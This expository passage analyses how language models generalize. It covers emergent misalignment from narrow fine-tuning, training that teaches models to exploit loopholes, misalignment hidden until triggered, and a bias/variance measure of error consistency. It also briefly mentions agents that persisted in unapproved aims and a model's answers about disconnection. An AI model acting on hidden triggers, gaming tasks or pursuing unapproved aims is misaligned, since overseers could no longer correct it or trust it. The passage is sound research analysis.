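Language models can also apply a pattern from their examples too widely. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. This behavior fits a rule of asking at least one question first, which was appropriate in every example.

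Fine-tuning can change behavior even further from the training examples. Brown and Young cite three papers on this. Jan Betley and colleagues describe *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. In a follow-up, Mia Taylor and colleagues found that training models to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks led to misaligned behavior elsewhere. Jan Dubiński and colleagues report in a 2026 paper that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

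These findings are evidence that training has some orderly effect on behavior outside its own distribution, since fine-tuning that only added noise there would not be expected to push answers toward misalignment. But a model can tend toward misaligned answers without having a consistent goal. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives such answers to 30 percent of unrelated questions. It might give them to the same 30 percent of questions every time, or to each question 30 percent of the time. Two attempts at the same question would always produce the same kind of answer in the first case, but only 58 percent of the time in the second. Even in the first case, the misaligned answers might not all promote the same outcome. A contextual trigger would explain some of the variation, but researchers would still need to examine what the triggered answers have in common.

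### Systematic and variable errors

Hägele and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in several language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They had each model attempt every task about 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance is the error from its answers differing from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across models from separate training runs, but Hägele and colleagues measure them across repeated attempts by a single trained model, which is the relevant comparison for goal pursuit.

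One of their versions measures squared distances between the model's answer and the correct one. The results for a question with four options show how the measure works:

| Model's behavior | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks one of the four answers at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

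The most reliable model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, however small the total error is. If a model passes a programming test with probability p, its total error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A system that pursues the intended goal and occasionally fails can therefore have high error-incoherence.

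Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more variable as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had more variable errors than shorter ones, although accuracy was almost the same, so the models' success rates do not fully explain the pattern.

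When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt. This is evidence that no fixed aim determines the model's answers to such questions. But different wordings can express the same position, and what a model writes about disconnection may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both systematic and variable. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions, errors tended to become more variable with size, though the trend was noisy. Part of this increase in variability could come from improvement, since a model that goes from always failing a question to sometimes answering it correctly has less bias and more variance.

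In a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. Greater size seems to have improved their grasp of the right objective more than their ability to follow it steadily over many steps. The function had only one lowest point and the training data showed how to reach it, so the test could not show which of two goals a model would prefer if both fit the data.

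Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective, so making an AI act as an optimizer should take considerable effort. This is another counting argument, and Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments for scheming applies to it too, since developers do not pick systems at random. The argument also covers only exact optimizers, but an agent can reliably bring about an outcome without being one, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the right end in level after level.

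Their measurements bear only indirectly on behavior outside the training distribution. Apart from the synthetic test, the tasks were existing benchmarks with well-defined answers, and the researchers did not deliberately change the distribution. They also believe that the training objectives were adequate for these tasks. The researchers expect that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting systematic error will dominate as models become more capable, because the other errors shrink. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals more important.

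An agent can also make variable errors while pursuing a stable goal. Suppose it tries to fix a bug in 30 separate attempts, succeeds in 20, and breaks a different part of the program in each of the other 10. Its failures are inconsistent, but it may have been aiming for the same outcome every time. Testing whether the agent pursues a goal would also require examining its successes and how it responds to obstacles, preferably on tasks where the intended goal and a plausible alternative require different actions.

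In 2026, AI laboratories reported cases of agents that persisted in aims nobody had approved. These reports alone do not show that the situations were off-distribution, because the agents' training data might have included similar tasks where the same persistence earned a reward. To show that they were, researchers would have to compare the situations with that data.
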